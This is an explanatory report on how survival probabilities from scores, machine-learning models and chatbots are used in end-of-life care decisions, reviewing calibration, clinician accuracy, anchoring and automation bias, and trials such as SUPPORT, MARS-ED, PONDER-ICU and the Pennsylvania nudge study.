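# How AI Advisors Should Present Survival Probabilities in End-of-Life Care Decisions

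## What is a prognostic estimate, and which end-of-life decisions does it reach?

A prognostic estimate is a stated probability that a patient will die or recover within some period, or a stated length of time the patient is likely to live. Doctors have always made such estimates from experience. Since the 1980s they have also had scores that convert measurements like blood pressure and kidney function into a risk of death. Many hospitals now run software that calculates this risk from the electronic health record and shows it in the patient's chart. Some clinicians also consult chatbots.

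The estimates matter most when someone is gravely ill and the people at the bedside must decide how much treatment to give. Life-sustaining treatment, such as mechanical ventilation, dialysis or drugs that support blood pressure, keeps a patient alive while organs fail. Some patients recover, but for others the treatment prolongs dying in a place they would not have chosen. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* cites a survey in which 70% of Californians said they would rather die at home; only 30% of deaths in 2009 happened there.

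### The decisions

Doctors often first use prognosis when deciding whether to admit a patient to intensive care. Beds are limited and the treatment is hard on the body, so they consider whether the patient is likely enough to benefit. For people with advanced disease, according to *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life*, a survival estimate can guide the choice between intensive hospital care and community or end-of-life services. Doctors who underestimate the risk of death may give intensive treatment that doesn't help, and may start too late on care that would have eased the patient's last weeks. If they overestimate the risk, they may turn away someone who would have lived.

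A "do not resuscitate" order tells staff not to try to restart the heart if it stops. In principle, it leaves every other treatment in place. In a time-limited trial, the team and the family agree to treat for a set period, perhaps a few days on a ventilator, and then check whether the patient has improved in ways they named beforehand. Many ethicists regard withholding a treatment (never starting it) as morally equivalent to withdrawing it (stopping it once it has begun), though clinicians often find withdrawing harder. A patient who cannot breathe unaided usually dies soon after staff remove the ventilator.

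Palliative care relieves symptoms and can run alongside treatment meant to prolong life. Hospice care is for people close to death who have mostly given up such treatment. In the United States, Medicare pays for hospice only if doctors certify that the patient probably has six months or less to live.

These choices are usually discussed in a goals-of-care conversation, a talk with the patient or family about what treatment should achieve and which treatments are acceptable. If the patient is unconscious or confused, a surrogate, often a relative, decides for them.

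These decisions require different estimates. A doctor weighing a resuscitation order needs the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest, and a doctor weighing intensive care needs to know how much better the patient would do with it than without it. Most prediction software instead gives the risk of death over a fixed period, based on patients who received whatever care was chosen for them at the time. A mistake also does far more harm when it leads doctors to withdraw ventilation from a patient who would have survived than when it leads to a palliative care conversation that could have waited.

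### The tools

William Knaus and colleagues published APACHE II, the best-known version of the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation, in 1985. It adds up points for twelve physiological measurements, age and chronic illness, and a formula converts the total into a risk of dying in hospital. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, followed in 1996. It scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, and doctors can repeat it daily to see whether a patient is getting better or worse. Intensive care units still use both scores widely, as Mokhtari-Dizaji notes in *Forecasting Mortality*, an article for the *Cornell Policy Review*.

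Machine-learning models, which came next, learn from past patients' records which combinations of facts went with death. One commercial example is the End of Life Care Index from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, which predicts death within a year. The model multiplies each input (age, diagnoses, laboratory results, medicines) by a weight and adds the products to get a total, LP. It then uses the logistic formula 1/(1 + e^(−LP)) to convert LP to a number between 0 and 1. An LP of 0 gives 0.5, and an LP of −1.1 gives about 0.25. Clinicians see the result as a score from 0 to 100.

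Epic meant the index to help teams choose patients for advance care planning, or talking through a patient's wishes before a crisis. Hospitals have decided for themselves what a score triggers. In the nine emergency departments that *Absence of Medical Record Documentation of Advance Care Planning Status* examined, a score of 30 or more set off an automatic alert, although 30 is in the middle of Epic's "medium risk" band. At Stanford, a different model's twelve-month estimates went to hospitalized patients' entire clinical teams, also to prompt conversations.

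Mokhtari-Dizaji also reports a survey finding that by 2024 about 71% of American hospitals had predictive AI built into their health records. That figure covers every sort of prediction, including missed appointments, so the share that displays a risk of death must be lower. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues) reviewed 121 studies up to February 2026. The largest category, with 51 studies, was predicting death or survival, but only 21 of the 121 had reached prospective deployment or clinical integration. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that developers had built most models on past records, often from a single hospital, and had tested few of them prospectively.

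Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the newest of these tools. Someone can check a risk score that a hospital installs, but a clinician can question a chatbot on a phone without anybody else knowing. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians said they used at least one AI tool in practice. The most common use was summarizing research, at 39%, while 17% used AI to help with diagnosis. The company behind OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians that draws on medical journals, told NBC News that about 65% of US doctors had used it in April 2026, according to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*.

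The company's figure measures the tool's reach but gives little indication of how much doctors rely on it. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues surveyed 54 clinicians who care for inpatients at one large urban American hospital in August and September 2025. Thirty-six used AI, 28 of them OpenEvidence, and 31 of the 36 had used it to help decide on management. Most did so in fewer than a quarter of encounters. Neither this survey nor the American Medical Association's reports how often clinicians ask a chatbot whether a patient will survive. In the Association's sample, about four in ten of those who considered using AI to predict health risks and treatment outcomes relevant to their work expected to be doing so by the end of 2026.

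Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, write that intensive care clinicians already use these models informally. They sort the uses by how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could undo it. They put drafting a discharge summary in the lowest tier and prognosis, triage and end-of-life decisions in the highest, where they advise against routine use outside supervised research. The framework is the consensus of six authors, who had no trials in intensive care to base it on.

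### What a probability means for one patient

A single patient either dies or survives, so a 90% risk of death is usually taken to mean that, among many patients who resemble this one in the facts the model uses, about 90 in 100 die.

Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 90% risk of dying in hospital. About 900 die and 100 live. The estimate allows for the 100 survivors, so they are not errors, but no one can use it to identify them in advance. If doctors stopped life-sustaining treatment for all 1,000 because of this estimate, those 100 would die too, and the hospital's records would then seem to confirm the poor prognosis.

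More information can sometimes split the group into smaller groups with different risks. If a doctor examines the same 1,000 patients, she might notice a sign that the software does not record. Suppose the risk of death is 82% for the 500 patients with the sign and 98% for the 500 without it. Ninety of the first group and ten of the second would live, for the same total of 100. The original 90% risk of death was right for the thousand, but the doctor has useful information about each patient that the estimate left out. "Patients like this one" always means patients who are alike in the respects that were recorded.

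Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the patients it gives a 70% risk of death will die. Calibration is necessary but not enough to make a model useful. Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025), in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, tested the Epic index on Stanford outpatients with metastatic cancer, meaning cancer that has spread. Of the 1,283 patients they could follow for a year, 297 (23%) died. A model that gave every patient a 23% risk would have been calibrated for that group, but it would not have helped the oncologists decide whom to talk to first.

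Such a program lacks discrimination, the ability to rank patients who die above patients who survive. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who lived. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Epic had reported 0.86 for cancer patients, but Gensheimer and colleagues measured 0.73. They measured 0.82 for a model that Stanford had built for cancer patients from 4,279 variables, including phrases in doctors' notes. One likely reason is that the Epic index leaves out cancer stage, which any oncologist would know, because hospitals do not reliably record it in a form the software can use.

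A high-risk flag from any test is also hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of the whole group that dies. Epic's high-risk flag, a score of 45 or more, caught 63% of the Stanford patients who died within the year, but it also flagged 30% of those who lived. Because 23% of the group died, 38% of flagged patients did (186 of 484). If a flag with the same error rates were used in a general population where 15 people in 1,000 die within a year, it would flag about 9 of those 15 and nearly 300 of the others, and only 3% of flagged patients would die. Epic's index did much better than that in the general population it was built on, where 1.5% of people died and 25% of flagged patients did.

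Gensheimer and colleagues also report that 65% of the 484 patients whom the Stanford model ranked highest died. This cannot be right, since 65% of 484 is more than the 297 deaths in the whole group. They report that the model caught 75% of all deaths, which implies that about 46% of the 484 patients died. The Stanford model still performs better, but by less than the reported 65% suggests.

A score may also look like a percentage without being one. Epic states that its index is not a calibrated probability, and its own figures support this, since 25% of patients in the general population with scores between 45 and 100 died. Because the index runs from 0 to 100, a clinician could easily misread a score of 60 as a 60% risk of death.

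Chatbots can have the same fault in a worse form. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the web version of ChatGPT the admission data of 435 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain and asked for each patient's risk of dying in hospital. They ran the test in March 2026 on GPT-5.3 Instant, which newer models have since overtaken. It ranked the patients fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.87 depending on the prompt, against 0.91 for a conventional model trained on patients from the same hospitals. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* reports a similar result from an earlier study of cardiac arrest survivors, in which ChatGPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.83 for clinical scores.

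The probabilities themselves were less reliable. In Kuo and colleagues' study, 86 patients died and 349 survived. With a plain prompt, ChatGPT gave 44% of the survivors a risk of death of about 50% or more. For the same patients, that share rose to 62% when the researchers added example cases, all of them patients who had died, and fell to 35% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning without examples. Kuo and colleagues ran no formal calibration analysis, but their figures imply that with the plain prompt, only about 35% of patients in the "50% or more" group died. A doctor might do reasonably well using such a system to decide whom to see first, but would often frighten families for no reason by repeating its percentages to them.

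### How accurate clinicians are without help

Flawed software may still predict survival better than an unaided doctor, so its accuracy should be compared with that of doctors. The most detailed figures come from patients with incurable cancer. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022) reports predictions by an estimated 431 doctors and 777 nurses for 1,833 patients newly referred to palliative care in England and Wales. For each patient, a doctor and a nurse agreed on a prediction of days, weeks or months. These joint predictions were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When doctors had to name a narrower period, usually a single week, they were right 32% of the time.

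Of the 697 wrong predictions about days, weeks or months, 503 were too long and 194 too short. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right in 77% of cases. But they predicted it for only 94 of the 251 patients who died that soon, so the absence of such a prediction was poor reassurance.

The doctors who were too hopeful when they chose a category were, as a group, close to exact when they gave percentages. They put the chance of surviving 30 days at 58.2% on average, and 60.3% of patients survived. At 60 days the figures were 43.1% and 43.2%. Some of this accuracy comes from averaging, since an overestimate for one patient cancels an underestimate for another. Still, the result suggests that the form of the question affects how accurate a doctor's prognosis looks, even when no AI is involved.

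Studies often find that clinicians overestimate how long cancer patients will survive. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* summarizes a Japanese study of 2,036 patients that counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within a third of the patient's actual survival. Clinicians were accurate for 35% of patients and overestimated survival for 45%. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, however, eight oncologists were accurate for 33.5% of 200 patients, underestimated survival for 43.5% and overestimated it for 23%. Their patients lived a median of 7.6 months, and the Japanese patients were already under palliative care. Perhaps doctors tend to guess towards the middle, overestimating survival for patients close to death and underestimating it for those who will live longer. Two studies cannot settle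 that, but they do show that no standard correction for optimism would suit every clinic.

Doctors' survival estimates, like a model's, can be accurate for a group but imprecise for individual patients. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, oncologists estimated a median survival for each of 102 patients with advanced cancer. Exactly half the patients lived at least as long as their estimate, but individual survival times varied widely around the estimates, most of which were round figures like 6, 9 or 12 months.

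The American Hospital Association's *Study looks at ability of physicians, nurses to predict outcomes* summarizes research on 303 patients in five intensive care units, whose doctors and nurses predicted survival and how well each patient would be functioning after six months. They predicted survival better than function, and were worst at predicting cognition, which many families most want to know about. They were more accurate when they felt confident, but the eight oncologists' confidence had no significant relation to their accuracy, so confidence is an uncertain guide. The most important finding here is that a statistical model predicted deaths in hospital and within six months significantly more accurately when it combined the clinicians' predictions with objective clinical variables than when it used those variables alone, so the clinicians knew something that the variables did not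 capture.

### Three biases, and what independent judgment means

That extra knowledge is only worth having if it survives contact with the machine's number. Psychologists describe three ways in which it may not.

Anchoring is when a number someone has already seen pulls their own estimate towards it. A doctor who would have put a patient's risk of death at 50% from the chart alone might settle on 75% after first seeing a model's estimate of 85% at the top of the record. That shift is learning if the model is good and has picked up something the doctor overlooked. It is a bias if the doctor moves further than the model's reliability justifies, and doctors usually cannot tell from how it feels which of the two has happened.

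Automation bias means following a machine's output when one's own information should have shown it to be wrong. For example, software might give a patient a 92% risk of death, largely because a nurse recorded no response to voice or pain. A doctor who knows that the patient was heavily sedated at the time, and that the missing response is therefore weak evidence about the brain, would show automation bias by accepting the 92% anyway.

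A framing effect is a change in decision caused by wording alone. A surrogate might ask the team to start dialysis when told that 10 in 100 patients like her father survive, but decline it when told that 90 in 100 die. The facts are identical, so the wording must have influenced at least one of her answers. Framing can affect clinicians' decisions too.

"The clinician's own judgment" has three parts. The first is an independent estimate that the clinician has formed from the patient and the record and could state without the machine. A second opinion that only repeats the first adds no information, and the gain from combining people with models in the intensive care study depended on the people having their own view.

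The clinician must also be able to notice when the model is wrong. That requires knowing what the model leaves out, such as cancer stage in Epic's index, and whether the patient resembles those it was trained on. General scepticism is not enough, because it would lead the clinician to reject good estimates along with bad ones.

The last part is weighing what the patient values, which a survival probability doesn't measure. Two people of the same age may each have a 30% chance of leaving hospital alive, and both would be likely to need daily care for the rest of their lives. One wants every chance of seeing a grandchild born, while the other has said for years that she would never want to live dependent on daily care. Even a perfect model would give them the same probability, though they should receive different treatment.

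## Does showing clinicians an estimate change what they do?

Anchoring and automation bias can affect care only if the estimate influences what clinicians do. In some trials, treatment changed little when clinicians saw survival estimates. In others, predictions from broadly similar models changed clinicians' behaviour within weeks. The trials differ in many ways, but much of the difference in results seems to depend on how the hospital used the estimates.

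A hospital can display a patient's survival estimate in the chart or in a report and let the clinician decide whether it matters. Or it can use software that compares each patient's estimate with a threshold and, when the estimate crosses it, prompts the clinician to take a specific step, such as holding a goals-of-care conversation or calling the palliative care team. In that case, the clinician may never see the probability behind the prompt.

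### Displayed numbers

*Predicting outcome after traumatic brain injury*, by the MRC CRASH Trial Collaborators, cites a 2005 survey of doctors who treat head injuries. 80% considered an accurate prognosis important when choosing specific treatments, and a similar share when deciding whether to withdraw treatment. Only a third thought their own prognoses were accurate.

Between 1986 and 1989, a study of 1,025 patients with head injuries in four British units gave doctors computer predictions of how patients would fare. Doctors cut their use of a specified set of intensive care measures by 39% in patients with the worst predictions. According to the MRC CRASH Trial Collaborators, computer predictions also lead doctors to use certain treatments more in patients with good predicted outcomes. A general shift in practice over the period could not easily explain changes in opposite directions.

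However, the number of recorded decisions to limit treatment stayed the same. A doctor who expects a patient to die may hold back from another procedure without recording a decision to do so. Some of that restraint was probably good for these patients, since they had little to gain from intensive care. But colleagues and families have much less chance to object to treatment withheld this way than to a recorded decision.

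The largest test of displayed estimates was SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments. Connors, Dawson and colleagues, including William Knaus of APACHE II, reported it in 1995 in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*. Before testing the estimates, they spent two years observing 4,301 patients in five American teaching hospitals. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation. Doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of death. According to their families, half the conscious patients who died in hospital were in moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

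The researchers then ran a two-year trial with another 4,804 patients, randomizing doctors by specialty group, which put 2,652 patients in the intervention group and 2,152 in the control group. The patients had life-threatening diagnoses, and 47% died within six months across both phases, so a prognosis could have mattered for many of them. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of the patient's chance of survival for every day up to six months, the likely outcome of resuscitation, and the likely degree of disability at two months. SUPPORT tested these estimates together with the help of a specially trained nurse, who met repeatedly with patients, families and staff to find out what patients wanted, explain likely outcomes and encourage planning.

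The intervention still made almost no difference. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed resuscitation with their doctor, compared with 37% in the control group. Connors and colleagues reported their five main outcomes as adjusted ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratio was 1.02 for the frequency and timing of do-not-resuscitate orders and 0.97 for days spent in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death. The confidence interval for those days ran from 0.87 to 1.07, so a reduction of much more than 13% is unlikely. Use of hospital resources did not fall (1.05), and reported pain was if anything slightly worse (1.15). The most hopeful result was a ratio of 1.22 for doctors' knowledge of patients' wishes about resuscitation, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.49. Doctors' knowledge may therefore have improved usefully, but any improvement did not change the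 care patients received.

Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, sorted critics' explanations for the trial's failure into eleven groups. Some critics said that staff had not carried out the intervention as designed, that doctors had found the nurses too easy to ignore, that the approach was too polite, or that the reports conveyed the information badly. Others thought the trial had started too late in each patient's illness or had measured the wrong outcomes. Lynn and colleagues examined ten of the eleven and judged each inadequate to explain the failure.

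Several of them, including Lynn, had worked on SUPPORT, so they were assessing criticisms of their own trial. Even if they were right about each explanation separately, several weaknesses together might have made the intervention fail. The most far-reaching explanation, which they left for a companion paper, is that SUPPORT was wrong to try to improve dying patients' experiences through better decisions about individual patients. If a hospital's routines determine most of what happens to a dying patient, a better-informed doctor will often still follow them.

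A more recent trial, MARS-ED, tested a machine-learning score called RISKINDEX on emergency patients at Maastricht University Medical Center in the Netherlands. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The score uses age, sex and at least four routine laboratory results to predict death within 31 days. Doctors first assessed the patient fully and answered questions about their own impression, such as whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days. In the intervention group, a researcher then showed them the score next to the average risk for emergency patients of the same age and sex. The doctors said whether the score was higher or lower than they expected and whether they wanted to change the treatment plan. The options included more tests, admission,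 intensive care, and adding or removing limits on treatment.

The results appeared in *Nature Communications* in December 2025, according to the registry entry that Syfrah reproduces. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that doctors saw the score for 644 of the 1,303 patients and changed the treatment plan for only one of them. Hospital admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar whether or not doctors saw the score, and 45 patients in each group died within 31 days. Yet the score had a higher AUROC (0.84) than the doctors' own answers (0.73 to 0.76) or standard scores such as APACHE II and SOFA (0.65 to 0.75).

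The score matched doctors' expectations for 46.8% of patients, was higher than expected for 26.6%, and was lower for 24.6%. So for about 330 patients, doctors saw a score that differed from their own impression. Although the score was the more accurate of the two, it led to a new plan for at most one of them.

This result has two limitations. The researchers asked for changes right after the doctors had settled on a plan, and people may be reluctant to admit that a number changed their minds. More importantly, 93% of the patients survived the month, and the typical decision was whether to admit someone or order another test. A 31-day risk of death often has little bearing on that decision. ReachMD reports that a subgroup of doctors rated the score's added value as low, and they may well have been right for most of these patients. MARS-ED shows that an accurate number can leave emergency care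 almost unchanged, but it is much weaker evidence about how the same number would affect a decision about life-sustaining treatment.

### Prompts

Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) reported the best-known trial of prompts in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*. The trial took place in 2019 at nine cancer clinics of the University of Pennsylvania Health System and covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. The researchers wanted more patients to have a "serious illness conversation", a structured talk about prognosis, priorities and goals of care. Every clinic started with usual care and switched to the intervention at a randomly chosen time (a stepped-wedge design), which let the researchers separate the effect of the intervention from changes that would have happened anyway.

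Every Thursday, a model estimated the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. Clinicians received an email telling them how many serious illness conversations they had held in the past four weeks and how they compared with colleagues. The email linked to a list of up to six of their highest-risk patients, leaving out anyone below 10%. On the morning of each listed patient's visit, the clinician got a text reminder to consider the conversation, unless they had opted out or had held one recently.

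The list described these patients as people "who may benefit" from a conversation. Manz and colleagues say it included names, earlier conversations and a box for opting out of the texts, but they do not mention the estimated risk. The intervention seems to have worked without showing clinicians the model's estimate of a patient's risk of death.

Conversations with high-risk patients rose from 3.6% of visits to 15.2%. Even before the intervention, every clinician had trained in holding these conversations and was getting weekly emails that compared their numbers with colleagues'. The intervention added the list, the text messages and a different version of the feedback. The trial cannot separate the effects of these additions, though Manz and colleagues suspect that the texts mattered most, because clinicians got them by default.

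Conversations also became more common among patients who were not listed, rising from about 0.8% of visits to 2.8%, as calculated from the study's figures. Because this group was so much larger, it accounted for slightly more than half of all the conversations held under the intervention (328 of 632). Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians got used to thinking about the risk of death. Clinicians may also have been trying to improve their tally, since a conversation with any patient counted towards it. Either way, much of the effect came from changing clinicians' habits and had little to do with information about a particular patient.

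About 85% of high-risk visits still had no recorded conversation. The trial also did not establish whether the extra conversations led to care that patients preferred. Among high-risk patients in the intervention period, the median predicted risk of death within six months was 36%, so by the model's estimates most of them would still be alive at that point. That is a defensible threshold for having a conversation but far too low for stopping treatment.

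Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in a hospital trial at Duke University, reported in *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning*. They randomized 70 attending physicians, who together cared for 314 patients at high risk of death. Half the physicians received an email and a page when a model flagged one of their patients. The messages recommended holding and recording an advance care planning conversation. These physicians recorded one for 34.7% of their patients, compared with 19.6% in the control group.

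The result is less impressive if one counts conversations recorded by any clinician. The figures are then 52.8% and 42.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some physicians who got the message may have held conversations that a colleague would otherwise have held. That could still be worthwhile if the attending physician is the right person to lead the conversation, but patients who would have had it anyway gain less.

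Wilson, Ramar and colleagues tested an AI tool at two Mayo Clinic hospitals in their trial, *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral*. The tool predicted patients' need for palliative care and triggered recommendations to consult palliative care specialists. The consultation rate was 44% higher than under usual care (confidence interval 11% to 92%). Patients in the intervention group also had fewer readmissions within 60 and 90 days, but Wilson and colleagues describe this evidence as exploratory. They analyzed only 1,717 of the 2,544 patients they randomized, which makes all these figures less certain.

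Prompts can also fail. The University of Missouri introduced an alert for patients whom a model scored above 50%, first in the medical intensive care unit and then throughout the hospital. *A Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support System to Improve End-of-Life Care* (November 2025) compares the 16 weeks before each introduction with the 43 weeks after. Staff recorded more advance directives, which set out a patient's wishes for future care, immediately after the alert began. But the rate had been falling steeply just before, so it might have recovered anyway. Palliative care consultations and do-not-resuscitate orders did not improve.

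The model ranked patients much less well in use than in development, and the hospital withdrew it after 16 months. *A Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support System to Improve End-of-Life Care* lists the design of the alert and problems in the wider hospital as other possible causes. Whatever the main cause, clinicians have good reason to ignore a prompt if its model keeps choosing the wrong patients.

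Some designs fall between a display and a prompt. *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* describes an Indiana pilot of one such design. On the second day after a patient was transferred from elsewhere, researchers sent the hospital doctor a message about the patient's risk of death. The doctors then answered questions, including whether they planned a goals-of-care conversation or a palliative care consultation. They planned one for 9 of 42 patients, compared with 4 of 42 from the month before the messages began.

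The pilot reports this difference as highly significant (p < 0.001), but that looks like a mistake. A standard chi-square test on 9 of 42 against 4 of 42 gives a p-value of about 0.13, so a gap at least this large would arise about 13% of the time even if the intervention had no effect. Doctors in the intervention group also had to answer a direct question about their plans, which alone may have prompted them to make one. They agreed that all 42 patients were at risk of dying but rated the risk as only mild for 17, so agreeing with an alert does not always mean that a doctor sees a serious risk.

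### Recording a prognosis or offering an alternative

All these trials changed several things at once. PONDER-ICU did not involve AI estimates, but it comes closer to separating the effect of a prognosis from the effect of an action. The trial, reported in *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025), covered 3,500 hospital stays in 17 intensive care units at 10 hospitals from 2018 to 2020. The patients were adults with a chronic serious illness who had been on a ventilator for at least 48 hours.

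It compared usual care with three versions of a form in the electronic health record. One prompted clinicians to record how well they expected the patient to be functioning in six months. Another prompted them to record whether they had offered a comfort-focused alternative to the current treatment and, if not, why. The third combined the two. Clinicians completed the forms for 75% of patients, at similar rates in each group, so a difference in compliance cannot explain the results.

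Asking about prognosis alone had no detectable effect. Among patients whose clinicians were asked about the comfort-focused alternative, 10.9% left hospital for hospice care, compared with 7.3% under usual care. After adjustment, the difference was 6 percentage points. Comfort-care orders also came earlier, after 3.6 days instead of 4.5. Asking about both had a similar adjusted effect on hospice use, though the lower end of the confidence interval was zero. None of the three approaches significantly changed the risk of dying in hospital or the trial's main outcome, length of stay.

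These positive results call for some caution because Courtright and colleagues made 66 comparisons, testing 22 secondary outcomes for each of three interventions. About three would be expected to look significant by chance even if nothing had any effect, and there were about that many significant results for hospice use and comfort-care orders combined. Chance is a less convincing explanation, though, because the changes were all in the kind of care the form had asked about, and all in groups whose form asked about it. Another trial should still repeat the comparison before hospitals rely on the result.

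Besides reminding clinicians of a fact, the form also asked them for a reason if they had not offered comfort-focused care, which made offering it the expected thing to do. The extra hospice care was an improvement if those patients, or their surrogates, wanted it, but the rates of hospice use don't show whether they did.

### Testing the explanations

The contrast between displays and prompts comes partly from what researchers counted. The Pennsylvania, Duke and Mayo trials used notes in the record to count how often clinicians did what they were prompted to do. MARS-ED looked for changes in treatment, which are harder to bring about. The evidence for prompts therefore mostly shows that clinicians do, or at least document, what they are prompted to do. But the choice of outcome cannot explain the whole contrast, because SUPPORT also counted conversations about resuscitation and found almost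 no increase.

#### Timing

An estimate may come too late to change what doctors do if they see it after they have made up their minds. MARS-ED fits this explanation well, because doctors saw the score only after making a plan. In the Pennsylvania trial, by contrast, clinicians got the text on the morning of the visit, when they could still act on it. PONDER-ICU fits the explanation poorly, because asking about prognosis and asking about comfort-focused care had different effects, even though both questions went to clinicians treating the same kinds of patients at a similar stage.

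None of these trials randomized when the estimate appeared, so they cannot show how much timing matters. Randomizing the timing would be valuable, because there may be a trade-off. The gain from combining human and machine predictions depends on clinicians forming their own view first. Showing the estimate late gives them a chance to do that, but it may also lead them to ignore the estimate.

#### Workload

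Van Dam and colleagues point out that emergency doctors are constantly interrupted. A displayed number gives them one more thing to interpret, but a good prompt can save clinicians some of that effort. In Pennsylvania, the software selected up to six patients a week and reminded clinicians about them at the right moment, so they did not have to look through hundreds of risk estimates.

The requested action still takes time. Manz and colleagues mention time constraints as one possible reason why most high-risk patients had no recorded conversation. The Duke results may also reflect work shifting from one clinician to another. Workload probably limits how much a prompt can achieve, but SUPPORT found no measurable benefit from providing a nurse to take on much of the communication.

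#### An attached action

The best-supported idea is that clinicians need a specific action to go with the number. In PONDER-ICU, clinicians who recorded a prognosis behaved as usual, while those who had to account for whether they had offered an alternative changed what they did. The successful prompts also all named an action. But the Missouri alert had little effect, and the SUPPORT nurses encouraged specific conversations without increasing them much. Naming an action doesn't guarantee a result, but it seems to help when the hospital chooses patients well and makes the request hard to overlook.

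The action an estimate prompts can also determine whether care becomes more or less intensive. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which an AI system read electrocardiograms and warned doctors when it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The benefit was mainly among patients the system had classed as high-risk. Topol writes in *when medical ai is lifesaving* that the warning typically led to a transfer to intensive care.

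These doctors took a high risk of death as a reason to treat more. The clinicians at Pennsylvania and Duke received a similar prediction as a prompt to discuss the goals of treatment. Both responses can be right, because some high-risk patients have a condition that doctors can reverse and others are near the end of an irreversible illness. A probability of death does not distinguish between them. A hospital that ties an action to that probability is guessing which kind of patient it has found, and clinicians need to be able to reject the guess.

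A hospital can go further and let the software carry out the action. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study of an alert that automatically called the rapid response team, the staff who go to patients who are getting worse. The hospital recorded more calls and fewer deaths, though this association cannot prove that the alert saved lives. Sending help without waiting for a doctor's approval makes sense when the worst likely result is an unnecessary visit, but that reasoning does not apply to limiting life-sustaining treatment.

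#### Outcomes that miss quiet changes

The remaining possibility is that displayed numbers change care in ways that most trials are too coarse to detect. The British head-injury study is the main reason to take this seriously. The predictions had no apparent effect on recorded decisions to limit treatment, but doctors used some intensive measures much less for the patients with the worst predictions.

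Averages can also hide changes in what doctors do. Suppose a unit has 100 patients with good predicted outcomes and 100 with poor ones, and doctors would normally give 60 in each group an intensive treatment. After seeing the predictions, they give it to 80 of the first group and 40 of the second. A third of the patients in the second group who would have been treated now aren't, but the total is still 120. A trial that compared only the totals would find no effect.

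This could have happened in MARS-ED, which compared overall admissions and intensive care use. The doctors also had to report any change in plan, and one who became slightly less inclined to push for another treatment might not have counted that as a change. The explanation works less well for SUPPORT, because one of its main outcomes was the number of days spent in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death. That outcome concentrated on patients who died, so increases among patients with good prospects could not have cancelled out a large reduction in it.

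PONDER-ICU's main outcome had a different limitation, because it could not reflect earlier comfort care for patients who then died in hospital. Courtright and colleagues counted every death as a stay at the 99th percentile, so that an intervention could not appear to succeed by shortening patients' lives. About 36% of patients died in hospital, and ranking them all at the top meant that the median stay was a survivor's. The researchers got similar results when they analysed the stays without ranking deaths this way, so the method was probably not hiding a large effect.

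To detect treatment changes that don't appear in recorded decisions, researchers would have to track each patient's treatments daily and compare patients with similar predicted risks whose clinicians did or did not see the estimate. They would also have to check whether anyone had discussed reducing treatment with the patient or surrogate. Until trials do this, a hospital that shows clinicians a patient's risk of death should not assume that doing so is harmless because recorded decisions haven't changed.

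## How far do clinicians move toward the machine's estimate, even when it is wrong?

Treatment records don't always show when a doctor's opinion of a patient's chances has changed, so psychologists measure the estimates directly. They ask someone for an estimate, show them advice, ask again, and calculate the shift toward the advice as a fraction of the gap between the first estimate and the advice.

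### The weight of advice

That fraction is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (machine estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of death at 40%, sees a machine estimate of 80% and settles on 60%. She has moved 20 of the 40 points between her estimate and the machine's, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the machine's. If she distrusted the machine and dropped to 30%, the weight would be −0.25. When the first estimate equals the machine's, the formula divides by zero, so researchers have to leave the case out.

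Some researchers prefer a version that always falls between 0 and 1. They divide the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining to the advice. This score doesn't show whether the doctor moved toward the advice or away from it. If a doctor starts at 40% and the advice is 80%, rising to 50% and dropping to 20% both score 0.25.

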